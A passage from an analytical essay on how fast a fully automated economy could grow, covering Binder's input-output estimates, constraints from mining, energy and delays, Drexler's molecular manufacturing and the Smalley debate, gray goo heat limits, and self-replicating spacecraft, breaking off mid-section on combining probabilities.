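Growth would force mining companies to work poorer deposits, where they need more equipment to produce the same amount of metal. Binder considers copper the most important case. The average ore was about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and is about 0.5 per cent now. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's stock of equipment would mean mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. Mines would then need about 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne as they do now, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times today's size. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper sits inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and the energy needed to extract it may increase by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

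However, aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment if designers accept thicker wires and somewhat larger motors. Iron, which a machine-building economy needs most, is plentiful. Binder estimates that poorer ores would reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

Fuel is a much tighter limit. People have already extracted about half of the oil they can recover. Binder estimates that the rest would be enough to build a second economy the size of today's, but not to reach five times today's size. Natural gas would start to run short when the economy reached eight to ten times today's size, after about three doublings. Coal would last much longer, but he thinks burning it on this scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

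The 0.70 in the table includes a single adjustment for all this, which doubles the equipment needed for mining and for oil and gas extraction. Binder also modelled economies that run entirely on electricity, and these grow more slowly. At costs projected for 2030, the rate before construction delays is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder acknowledges that four hours of storage would not power a factory through the night, so a real solar economy would need more batteries and grow even more slowly.

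If construction delays reduced these rates by the same proportion as in the table, an all-electric economy would double every 20 to 22 months instead of every 14. Binder's article for general readers also puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than to one. The figure without fossil fuels seems better for estimating sustained growth, because an economy that relied on oil and gas could double only a few times before having to change its energy supply.

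### Delays and consumption

A factory absorbs steel and concrete for months before it produces anything. At today's growth rates the wait costs little, but in an economy that doubles every year, the same materials could have gone into equipment that was already producing more equipment. In the one-product economy, a delay of t years changes the formula to

(g + d) × e^(gt) = (1 − a)/b,

because new equipment must fit an economy that will be e^(gt) times as large when the equipment is ready. With the earlier numbers, a delay of six months reduces g from 0.68 to 0.51, and a delay of two years reduces it to 0.32.

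Binder uses average delays of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Materials go into a building gradually, so an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build, so his assumption requires building faster than usual, but not at record speed.

Consumption makes the largest difference of all, and the size of its effect depends on human choices more than on engineering. Binder uses a standard economic formula:

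growth rate = (g − ρ)/η

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 0.1 and η is 1.5, a maximum rate of 0.59 becomes about 0.33, close to the table's figure. Economists estimate η from how people save now, but nobody has had to choose how much to save when output could double in a year. Competition might increase saving. In Binder's example, two countries start equal, and after two years the one that reinvests everything produces about twice as much as the one that reinvests half.

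### Getting there from today's economy

These rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. The American economy makes many consumer goods and services but relatively little machinery, so it would have to change before it could grow this fast. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates how long that would take, using 71 broad sectors. Binder models a planner who chooses where to invest at every moment without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level.

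Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because it is now small compared with what the planner can divert to it. Electricity and other utilities take longest, since they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of equipment, so Binder uses them to measure overall growth. At emergency hours, with no construction delays and as much reinvestment as possible, utilities double in 2.4 years. With a half-year delay and half of output invested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30 per cent of output invested, which is closer to current behaviour, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

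Extra saving stops speeding up growth once about 70 per cent of output goes to investment, because the machine-building industries can't use any more. Converting existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at best, because people still need most of them and some, such as houses, are of little use for making turbines.

A simpler calculation shows that the size of the investment matters little. If investors put 13 per cent of national income into a separate, fully automated industry every year, that industry would match the existing economy in about five years. If they put in only 0.1 per cent, it would take about twelve. Investing 130 times less delays this by only about seven years, because the automated industry soon grows mostly by reinvesting its own output.

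All these times are optimistic in one respect, because the planner finds the fastest possible route. Real investors would have to guess which machines would be scarce, and many would wait to see whether the robots worked. Binder mentions this initial hesitation but doesn't include it. But industry may have moved a long way towards automation before AGI arrives, which would shorten the transition.

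### Changing the production methods

The results so far assume that robots take over human jobs in factories designed for people, so Binder regards them as conservative. The third part of his series still covers only technology that exists or once existed, but it allows production methods to change.

He is most confident about removing what only human workers need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll departments. Combined with construction times as short as the fastest demonstrated so far, this brings the maximum rate at emergency hours to 0.88 a year. Equipment could also be cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, so the machine would be a negligible part of the total for most of that time.

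Older production methods could also speed up growth. American industry has spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also increased the equipment needed per unit of output. As a result, the country's von Neumann growth rate has more than halved since 1947. If robots made labour cheap again, a steel mill with many workers and little machinery might be the better choice. When Binder had a computer choose the best method for each comparable product from the tables of five years between 1947 and 2017, the growth rate rose substantially.

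Binder's central estimate after all these changes is a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This assumes that people reinvest everything. With the consumption formula above, the doubling time becomes roughly 7 to 14 months. Binder has not recalculated the costs of mining and energy for the new methods. The estimate is also less secure than the yearly doubling because it combines techniques that nobody has used together. It is easy to believe that factories could run without offices, but much harder to know whether a mill from 1947 would run well with robots.

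### What the figures take for granted

All these figures are conditional forecasts. A reader who reposted Binder's interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thought the analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

Binder considers what would happen if machines could not do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects that someone would have automated the remaining tasks by then. Twenty-fold growth is a little over four doublings, so even partial automation could allow several years of very fast growth. But this works only if the freed workers can do the remaining work. If that work consisted of installing precision grinding machines or tracing faults in a chip plant, training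 enough people might take longer than the doublings.

The input-output tables are also in dollars, whereas growth depends on physical quantities. Dollar figures have worked well over short periods. In 1945 Leontief projected how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. An industrial explosion would be a much harder test, because machinery's share of output would rise about 16-fold and relative prices would change with it. A sector's average mix of inputs could then be a poor guide to what it would need. The tables also treat the United States as a closed economy, so they count imports as if American industry had made them by American methods.

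Averages matter most for chips. Chipmaking equipment is a small part of all physical capital in the tables, so the model can expand it without much effect on the rest. But a small part can still limit how fast the whole grows, as it did for the factory that imported its chips. Very few suppliers can build the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips, so production of these machines might not be able to double every year.

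Binder doubts that chips would be the main constraint. He argues that they are cheap relative to everything else the economy builds, so investors could pay for a very large expansion and start it early to make up for the long lead times. Manufacturers could also make more chips with older designs, which need less specialized equipment. He admits that he has not studied the question in detail and that one of his broader sectors could contain a hidden bottleneck. This is probably the most important gap in his calculation, which depends on every sector growing together.

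### Why most economists expect far slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to yearly growth at best, according to Binder. In a well-known 2024 analysis, Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American GDP by a total of about 1 per cent over ten years. Binder objects that the analysis in effect assumes AI's abilities will stay at their 2023 level. He argues more generally that anyone who forecasts slow growth is forecasting that full automation won't happen. He concedes that they may be right, but thinks whether full automation will happen is a question about technology that economics can't settle.

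This reply counters some of the economists' arguments. In Binder's calculation, the economy grows by building more of the same machines with the same designs, so it doesn't need new ideas, which may be getting harder to find. In standard theory, a leading economy does need new ideas to keep growing, but that theory assumes that nobody can manufacture workers. Slow adoption could delay the start of this growth by some years but would not stop it.

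The cost disease argument is partly about what to measure. When machines make goods cheaper, services that people still provide take up a larger share of spending. Suppose people spend $20 on manufactured goods and $80 on services that only humans can provide. Factories then produce ten times as many goods at a tenth of the price, while the services stay the same. Total output rises by 180 per cent at the old prices (from $100 to $280), but by only 22 per cent at the new prices (from $82 to $100). An economist could predict modest GDP growth and Binder a tenfold increase in steel and machinery without contradicting each other. Binder forecasts physical output because he thinks military power and material living standards depend on it.

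Lack of demand is a more serious objection. Growth at the maximum rate requires most output to go into new factories, and investors will build those only if they expect to profit. Binder answers that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and that rival countries would want the industrial capacity for its own sake. But a tenfold increase is only a little more than three doublings. After that, continued growth would depend increasingly on arms races, huge public projects or demand for things that nobody buys today.

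Economists also suspect that some overlooked bottleneck would appear. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell points out that such a bottleneck might stop growth sooner than the models predict, but that if it has been holding the economy back all along, AI might also relieve it and produce more growth than expected. He gives the example of research teams, which struggle to divide up a large project because each person only partly understands what the others are doing.

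Some forecasts that do include widespread automation show very fast growth. The GATE model, which links investment in chips to the automation of tasks, has a default scenario in which world GDP grows by 23 per cent in 2027. In *Techno prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the hosts are astonished by this figure, even though they describe the model's growth theory as fairly standard. Its assumptions about how quickly computing power leads to automated work are more unusual, which supports Binder's view that the real disagreement is about automation.

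In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, one participant gives explosive growth a 65 per cent chance once AI automates the vast majority of human tasks. He defines explosive growth as at least ten times the average yearly rate of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. If the past rate was about 3 per cent, the threshold is about 30 per cent. Binder's rate of 0.32 a year, which includes consumption, amounts to about 38 per cent and would meet that threshold if it lasted a decade and GDP grew as fast as physical output.

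Binder's calculation is strong evidence that ordinary costs and delays would not keep a fully automated economy growing at today's pace. Even with present working hours, and with robots and computing at ten times his central cost, the maximum growth rate is 0.33 a year. If only half of output were reinvested, the economy would double in about four years. Mining, energy and delays would lengthen that time further, but they would be slowing an economy that was growing several times faster than today's. Growth would fall back to 3 per cent only if the economy needed an input that machines could not make.

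### Doublings in days or weeks

Forethought's note describes growth much faster than a yearly doubling. Manufacturers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. From experience in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of robots to halve after the number of robots has doubled one to five times. If robots took half as much effort to make, their growth rate would double.

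This assumption cannot hold indefinitely. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, the three after that take nine months, and so on. The total never exceeds six years, so the number of robots would become infinite within that time. The learning curves do not show when the assumption stops holding.

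Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate a limit on how fast a robot industry could grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days under ideal conditions, which they take as proof that a replicator with a brain can reproduce that fast. They acknowledge that flies are weak and simple, but a larger difference is that flies get most of their complex molecules ready-made from fruit and yeast, whereas a robot industry would have to start from ore and rock.

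Davidson and Hadshar also estimate the effect of learning up to the point where robots use 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. That would be enough for about 10¹⁴ humanoids, a billion times as many as people have built. Depending on the learning rate, the doubling time falls to a few days, a few hours or less than a second. Nobody could build a factory in under a second, so the method clearly breaks down somewhere in the range they apply it to. They add that factories or other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and slow robot production. Their claim that doublings could take days or weeks is much less well supported than the estimate of one year, which at least starts from measurements of existing industry.

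The fourth part of Binder's series gives a firmer limit, based on energy. A power source can't multiply faster than it produces the energy needed to build another one. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it, and an economy that depends on such panels can't grow by more than a tenth a day. Binder estimates that in an all-electric economy with present solar technology, the power sector would take about 1.6 years to produce as much energy as it took to build, which limits growth to 0.64 a year.

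Binder then designs a system for rapid reproduction. Its solar panels are thin plastic films with light-absorbing layers of a crystal called perovskite. Robots would unroll them on the ground and replace them after a year. In about ten days, the system would generate as much energy as was used to make it, including its battery storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. After adding the factories that make the system and the time that each step takes, he finds that it could double no faster than about every 16 days. For other versions of the design, this figure ranges from 9 to 23 days, provided the factories are close together.

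These are limits for energy supply alone, and they depend on materials that manufacturers have not yet produced on a large scale. In Binder's model of present technology, even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate of the whole economy only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tool production would then limit it. He has made no comparable estimate for robots, vehicles and chips, but thinks their long supply chains could limit growth more than energy does.

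## Molecular manufacturing and self-replicating spacecraft

The fastest-growing bacteria double in 15 to 20 minutes, and Eric Drexler's proposal for molecular manufacturing aims for similar speeds with nonliving machinery.

### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually mix reactants and let them collide at random. Drexler proposed holding a reactive molecule at the tip of a tiny arm and pressing it against a chosen spot on the object under construction, so that a bond forms only there. He calls this mechanosynthesis. The arm only positions the molecule, which then bonds through ordinary chemistry. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* describes a possible arm of a few million atoms, about 100 nanometres long, with roughly 100 moving parts.

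A smaller mechanical arm can make more movements per second because its tip has less distance to travel. At one metre per second, a tip that travels a metre per movement makes one movement a second, while a tip that travels a micrometre makes a million. In a debate with the chemist Richard Smalley, published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003), Drexler concludes that shrinking a factory's moving parts a millionfold would raise its output per kilogram by the same factor.

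Each arm's output would still be minute. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so an arm that added a million atoms a second would take 1.6 trillion years to place them all. Finishing in a day would take about 580 trillion arms working at once, which is why Drexler was interested in self-replication. Starting from one assembler, 49 doublings would be enough. At 1,000 seconds per copy, Drexler's illustrative pace in *Engines of Creation*, that would take less than 14 hours. If each assembler had 70 million atoms, Freitas's estimate for a simple one, together they would weigh about a gram.

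Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes a different machine, a desktop factory with arms in fixed positions and conveyors between them. Open Philanthropy (2015) considers it important to distinguish the capabilities the two books describe. Much of Drexler's argument with Smalley was confused because the two men had different machines in mind.

### The exchange with Smalley

Smalley had won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, cage-shaped carbon molecules. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, September 2001), he predicted that Drexler's robots would never arrive. Finney (2001) quotes his reasons at length in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*.

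The electrons that hold atoms together respond to every atom nearby, so an arm that inserts one atom disturbs the atoms around it. Smalley argued that the robot would need an extra arm to control each of those atoms. But the arms would not all fit, because their tips are also made of atoms and the reaction takes place in a space about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. The tips would also stick to the atoms they carried and often fail to release them in the right spot, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

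Drexler and seven co-authors replied that year in *A Debate About Assemblers*, which Drexler cited in a 2003 open letter to Smalley. In the letter, he accused Smalley of attacking a machine that nobody had proposed. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without fingers, and assemblers would not need fingers either. When two molecules react, their atoms stay bonded to neighbouring atoms, which hold them in place.

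Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but pointed out that the enzymes we know work in water. Living things therefore can't make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. An assembler that worked in water could not build most modern technology, and one that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that "has eluded us for centuries". He also asked how an assembler would detect and correct its errors.

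Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and arms, rather than a solvent, would bring the reactants together and keep other molecules away, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the position, the reactants or the neighbouring atoms, or choose something else to build. He claimed that suitable reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer.

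In his last letter, Smalley conceded that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but predicted that they would usually react in the wrong way. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list". He thought that making more reactions reliable would take a large group of atoms around each reaction to guide it, much like an enzyme, and that this required a liquid.

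Smalley never explained why the guiding atoms had to be in a liquid. In June 2004, Drexler wrote that he had yet to find a scientist willing to endorse this part of the argument, according to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*. But Drexler's own case rested on calculations, and he had no experiment showing that a machine could build something one molecule at a time. Smalley's point about the length of the list was therefore reasonable, and only experiments could settle it.

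Freitas and Merkle add that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections apply to mechanosynthesis, not to self-replication. Even if he was right about both, a factory that works with castings and screws could still copy itself.

### Placing atoms in 2026

The most direct experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp needle over a surface and measures the tiny current across the gap. CBN uses a modified version, in which it scatters tall molecules on a silicon wafer and lowers a flat-topped silicon chip towards them. Each upright molecule acts as a needle that images the chip and as a tool that can change it.

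Somewhereville's *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2026) describes how the company first used such a tool to remove hydrogen atoms from silicon. The calculated energy barrier to moving an atom is about 1.2 electronvolts when the surfaces are further apart. The barrier disappears at a critical distance, so bringing the surfaces together is enough to transfer the atom.

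In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported that they could add atoms too. Their tool is a small cage of atoms on three legs, with a pair of carbon atoms on top and an iodine atom as a protective cap. Working at 4 kelvin, four degrees above absolute zero, they place a carbon pair as follows:

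1. They knock two hydrogen atoms off the chip with voltage pulses, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms.
2. They strip the iodine off the tool to expose the carbon.
3. They switch off the voltage, line up the tool with the bare silicon, and bring the two together and apart again. Each approach goes 50 picometres deeper than the last, less than half the length of the carbon pair, until an image shows that the tool has changed.
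4. They examine the chip with a fresh molecule to check that the carbon is where they wanted it.

The team arranged nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in the shape of an X. They also made chains of four atoms by attaching new pairs to pairs already on the chip. The four steps for building two such chains side by side had success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, so the chance of getting all four right in a row is about 70 per cent.

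These reactions took place in a vacuum without water or enzymes, which is good evidence against Smalley's claim that such controlled chemistry needs a liquid. The tool also released its carbon, which shows that sticky fingers are not a general obstacle. Smalley's worry about unwanted reactions holds up better. When Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon, it deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled a silicon atom out of the chip instead. They could seldom plan more than about five steps. Cowie and colleagues did much better because hydrogen covered the silicon everywhere except at the two sites they had prepared. Smalley was right that the atoms around a reaction have to guide it, but a solid surface can supply those atoms.

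Drexler's advice to change the reactants also worked. Blue and colleagues replaced a germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 trials, 100 of them at a less extreme 77 kelvin. The researchers credit the carbon atom, although they had changed the legs too. Even with no failures in 163 trials, the true failure rate could still be about 2 per cent.

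Both papers are preprints from the company that hopes to profit from the method, and an outside laboratory would need to repeat the work. Even if their results are correct, they leave most of Drexler's proposal untested. The molecular arm in one of his designs has 4 million atoms, over 200,000 times as many as the X. If a machine placed carbon pairs with 97 per cent success, an arm of that size would contain about 60,000 mistakes. The demonstrated structures lie on a surface, and each tool carries only one pair of carbon atoms before the team moves to a new tool. The team also takes an image after each approach, which is too slow for a million operations a second. A large, refrigerated laboratory instrument does the positioning, and nobody has built a molecular arm that could replace it, let alone one that could build another arm.

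In his 2003 letter, Drexler recommended first making simple machines in water from self-assembling molecules, then using those machines to make better ones. DNA is a convenient material for this because its strands stick together in predictable ways. Since 2006, researchers have folded it into designed shapes, a technique known as DNA origami. In 2018, a group in Munich built a DNA platform with an arm that electric fields could swing between positions.

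Protein design has advanced further, with much help from AI. David Baker won half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. The other half went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. Researchers can now design proteins that bind to a chosen molecule or speed up some reactions, and use bacteria to make trillions of copies.

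This solves the problem of numbers that mechanosynthesis still faces, but only because living cells do the manufacturing. DNA and protein machines are soft and generally need water, so Smalley's doubts about making silicon and steel this way remain relevant. Nobody has yet combined the complementary strengths of the two approaches in a machine that makes general-purpose products.

### Gray goo

*Engines of Creation* also introduced the fear that replicating assemblers might escape and turn the living world into copies of themselves, which Drexler called "gray goo". In his illustration of exponential growth, a replicator in a bottle of chemicals copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and its copies do the same. After ten hours there are 68 billion. At that rate they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the chemicals would run out first.

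*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) was the first quantitative analysis of how far real replicators could get. "Ecophagy" means eating the environment. Freitas concentrated on living matter because it provides both carbon and energy. Rock contains very little of either, so machines that relied on it would run short of both.

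Without other limits, the time to convert the biosphere would be

t = τ × ln(M ÷ m),

where τ is the time a replicator needs to process its own mass, m is the mass of the first one and M is the final mass. Freitas estimates that τ could be 100 seconds for a machine of 70 million atoms. There is enough carbon in living things for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators, which gives a time of 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours.

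Replicators would also need time to spread. Drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second, they would take almost a month to cover the Earth from one place, but only about six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced places. An attacker could therefore shorten the delay by releasing them in many places, which would not happen in an accident at one laboratory. Chemical shortages would also slow replication. The designs Freitas looked at contain up to 41 times as much sulphur, by share of weight, as living matter, so replication could take 41 times as long unless designers found a substitute.

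The most important limit is heat. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of replicator releases about 100 megajoules. At that rate, converting the whole biosphere, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, would release some 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets hotter. The shortest time in which it could lose the heat without exceeding a temperature T is

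t = E ÷ (4πR²εσT⁴ − S).

Here E is the heat released, R is the Earth's radius, ε describes how well its surface radiates (0.97), σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant and S is the power of the absorbed sunlight, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The table applies this formula to the entire biosphere. Like Freitas's model, it ignores greenhouse gases, so the Earth starts at about 8 °C.

| Highest average temperature | Warming | Time at 100 MJ per kg | Time at 0.1 MJ per kg |
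|---|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 4 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 19 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 92 °C | 16 days | 23 minutes |

Freitas estimates that replicators would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere if they warmed the planet by 4 °C. Faster replicators would be detectable by their heat, and above 100 °C they would boil the water in the organisms they were digesting. Very slow ones would produce little heat, but they would have to consume between 0.4 and 10 per cent of the biosphere each year to outpace its regrowth.

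The last column shows how much depends on the energy assumption. Drexler thinks 0.1 megajoules per kilogram may be possible in theory, in which case heat would provide almost no protection. Freitas replies that no known design comes close, and that plants, after billions of years of evolution, use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon. This is a good argument about early replicators, but it is weaker for those built in the distant future.

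The heat would also give little warning at the beginning. With a limit of 27 °C, replicators could multiply freely until they made up 0.001 per cent of the biosphere, which would take under two hours at the fastest rate. The remaining 17 doublings would take about seven months. That might be long enough to respond, but the defences Freitas has in mind use molecular machines as advanced as the replicators. His analysis makes an unstoppable catastrophe within hours look unlikely if someone is watching for replicators and already has those machines.

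Freitas thinks such a replicator is highly unlikely to arise by accident, because building a machine that could digest nearly every kind of organic matter and operate outdoors would take long, deliberate work. In the near term, he is more concerned about simpler machines that consume one uniform material, such as tyre rubber or the tar in asphalt roads.

In 2004, Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. They said a machine that carried its own factory, power supply and chemical plant would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. A desktop factory could instead use specialised machines fixed in place, with prepared chemicals, electricity and instructions supplied from outside. It could still make the parts for another factory, so output could grow exponentially, but it couldn't escape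 and survive in the wild. That year, Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo".

The argument depends on deliberately keeping closure low, as Ellery would by withholding salt from his lunar factories. It is convincing about accidents, since no manufacturer would have reason to build the dangerous kind of machine, but it does not address someone who wants a weapon. Drexler himself considers arms control a far greater issue than runaway replicators.

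### Spacecraft that reproduce

A spacecraft that reproduces at another star needs high closure, because no supplier is near enough to help. It would have to travel, stop, mine, refine, manufacture and launch copies, and each stage has its own difficulties.

A spacecraft travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun. Electronics can last that long. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, was still sending data more than 47 years later. But Voyager travels at about 17 kilometres a second and would need some 75,000 years to cover the same distance. Accelerating a kilogram to a tenth of the speed of light takes at least 4.5 × 10¹⁴ joules. A 443-tonne payload would need 2 × 10²⁰ joules, about a third of the energy humanity uses in a year, before counting fuel or losses.

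The probe then has to stop. Braking with a rocket more than doubles the fuel needed, because the rocket also has to accelerate the fuel it will later use for braking. If a rocket needs nine tonnes of fuel per tonne of payload and structure to reach cruising speed, it needs 99 tonnes to reach that speed and stop again. Project Daedalus, a British design study of the 1970s, avoided the problem by having its probe fly past the target star. A replicating probe can't do that. It might brake with a magnetic field that drags against the thin gas between stars, but nobody has tested this near the required speed.

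On arrival, the probe would have to find a suitable asteroid or moon without a prior survey, dig up material in weak gravity, separate the elements and make parts from them. Making electronics is likely to be the hardest stage, for the same reasons as on the Moon. The probe would then have to build engines and produce fuel for each copy. Daedalus would have needed some 50,000 tonnes of fuel just to fly past its star. Each launch would also have to succeed without help from Earth.

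### Three designs

Robert Freitas published the first quantitative engineering study of such a probe in 1980, adapting Daedalus to carry a 443-tonne seed. The seed would spend 500 years copying itself and expanding into a large industrial complex, which would then build new probes, each carrying one seed. The long delay is a sensible way to keep the seed small, since the industry can add equipment as it grows. But the seed must already be able to make everything the later equipment requires, including chips or machines that can make chips. Freitas's design therefore depends on a factory with complete closure that fits into a spacecraft, and nobody has demonstrated complete closure in anything smaller than the world economy.

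The 500-year building time also affects how fast probes could spread. A common estimate is that probes moving at a tenth of the speed of light could fill a galaxy like ours in as little as half a million years. In that time, a probe that never stopped could travel 50,000 light years, about half the width of the Milky Way. If probes instead travel ten light years at a time and spend 500 years building successors at each stop, each hop takes 600 years, and covering 50,000 light years takes 3 million years.

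Even 3 million years is short compared with the age of the galaxy. The physicist Frank Tipler argued in 1981 that if other civilisations existed, their probes should already be here, so the absence of probes means there are no other civilisations. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that an intelligent civilisation would avoid building anything so likely to get out of control. Freitas doubted that we would notice probes that reproduced more slowly. So the absence of visible probes is poor evidence about whether engineers could build one.

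Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein proposed a less ambitious probe in 2021, based on current and near-term technology. It would make 70 per cent of its own mass from local materials and carry the microchips, solar cells and other circuitry from Earth. This avoids the hardest part of the manufacturing but ends exponential growth. A probe meant to produce ten copies would have to carry the remaining 30 per cent of each, which adds up to three times the mass of a finished probe, and replication would stop after the tenth copy. The design makes more sense for exploring the Solar System, where Earth can send more parts. It depends on robots mining and refining material in space and turning it into working spacecraft parts without human help, which has not been demonstrated. So far, spacecraft have brought back small samples of asteroids, and an instrument on a NASA rover has made oxygen from the Martian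 air.

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg argued that a civilisation able to use the resources of its own solar system could send replicating probes to every galaxy the probes could ever reach, and described a way to start within 32 years. Machines would take apart Mercury and build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, from the material. The swarm could easily power the launches, since the Sun gives off the 2 × 10²⁰ joules calculated above in about half a microsecond.

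Their plan therefore moves the difficulty from the launch to the construction of the swarm. If mining started with 1,000 tonnes of equipment and the equipment had to grow to a thousandth of Mercury's mass, it would need about 48 doublings, or one every eight months for 32 years. Binder's most optimistic estimate for industry on Earth, which can start from existing supply chains, is a doubling every four to eight months. No one has demonstrated an industry that can replicate at this pace in space for three decades, and the probes would still have to brake and rebuild an industry at their destination. The calculation gives good reason to think that energy and raw materials do not rule out intergalactic settlement, but the 32-year forecast assumes that the replicating machines already work.

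### What better AI could supply

Physics permits both scenarios as far as anyone knows, but the evidence is better for molecular manufacturing. The ribosomes in every living cell show that molecular machines can build other molecules from instructions, though only in water and with a limited range of products. Self-replicating spacecraft have no comparable precedent. People have sent probes out of the Solar System, and laboratory robots have assembled simple copies of themselves from prepared modules, but no machine has mined raw materials and manufactured a copy of itself from them.

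AI would probably help more with molecular manufacturing. It could search through possible tools, simulate which bonds would break first, run many microscopes day and night, and recognise the outcome of a reaction from a microscope image. Blue and colleagues already mention machine learning as an option for this last task. AI's success with proteins is encouraging but may not carry over directly. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had determined over decades, whereas Cowie and colleagues report 351 attempts at a handful of reactions, so researchers would first have to collect much more data. Placing a million atoms a second would also take new hardware, with many arms working in parallel, because better software could not make a cryogenic microscope work that fast.

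A reproducing spacecraft needs AI more than any other machine in these scenarios, because it would have to run mines and factories, diagnose faults and redesign its equipment without outside help. An AGI as Binder defines it could presumably do this work. It could also design better engines and test them in the Solar System, but it could not shorten the test of the complete system by much. If the first probe traveled at a tenth of the speed of light and construction took Freitas's 500 years, Earth would wait about 546 years after launch to learn whether the probe had reproduced. By contrast, a team trying a new molecular tool can see within one experiment whether the carbon stayed on the silicon.

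## How the scenarios depend on earlier developments

AI that can run factories is only part of what self-replicating industry on Earth would need. The scenario depends on at least five conditions:

1. AI can do the cognitive work that production needs.
2. AI can control machines reliably.
3. The machines together make all their own parts.
4. All this costs less than human labour.
5. People permit and finance it.

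The scenario requires all five, so its probability depends on how likely each condition is and on how the conditions affect one another.

### What would show that each condition holds

Good evidence for the first condition would be companies giving an AI a whole project, such as designing a production line and ordering its equipment, and paying less than an engineering firm charges for equally good work. Test scores are weaker evidence because most tests are short and have answers that someone can check. AI companies are a sensible place to look first because they have the best models and strong reasons to use them. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". In November, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outside reviewers had concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions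 to training models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

As evidence of reliable control, a manufacturer could publish a year's record of every human intervention, including repairs, in several plants that make different products. A record from a single production line would be weaker evidence, because engineers can adapt one line to almost any robot.

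The world's industry already makes all its own parts, but with people's help. If an automated group of mines, power stations and factories built a second group that could build a third, it would show that machines can do this without people. Observers would have to record everything the first group received from outside, especially chips.

A robot's price is a poor guide to whether its labour is cheaper than a person's. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500 and that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. A $20,000 robot that worked 6,000 hours a year for three years would cost about $1.10 an hour, before electricity, computing and repairs. If every four robots needed one supervisor earning $30 an hour, that would add $7.50 an hour to the cost of each robot. Better evidence would be manufacturers buying robots for ordinary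 work without subsidies, and opening new plants without hiring many people.

Even without a ban, someone has to approve and pay for the mines, power lines and factories, so the evidence of permission would be finished projects.

The five conditions overlap, so treating them as separate counts some difficulties twice. For example, machines can't make all their own parts unless something controls them reliably, and a robot that often fails is also expensive.

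### Combining the probabilities

The probability that all five conditions hold is a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier conditions already hold:

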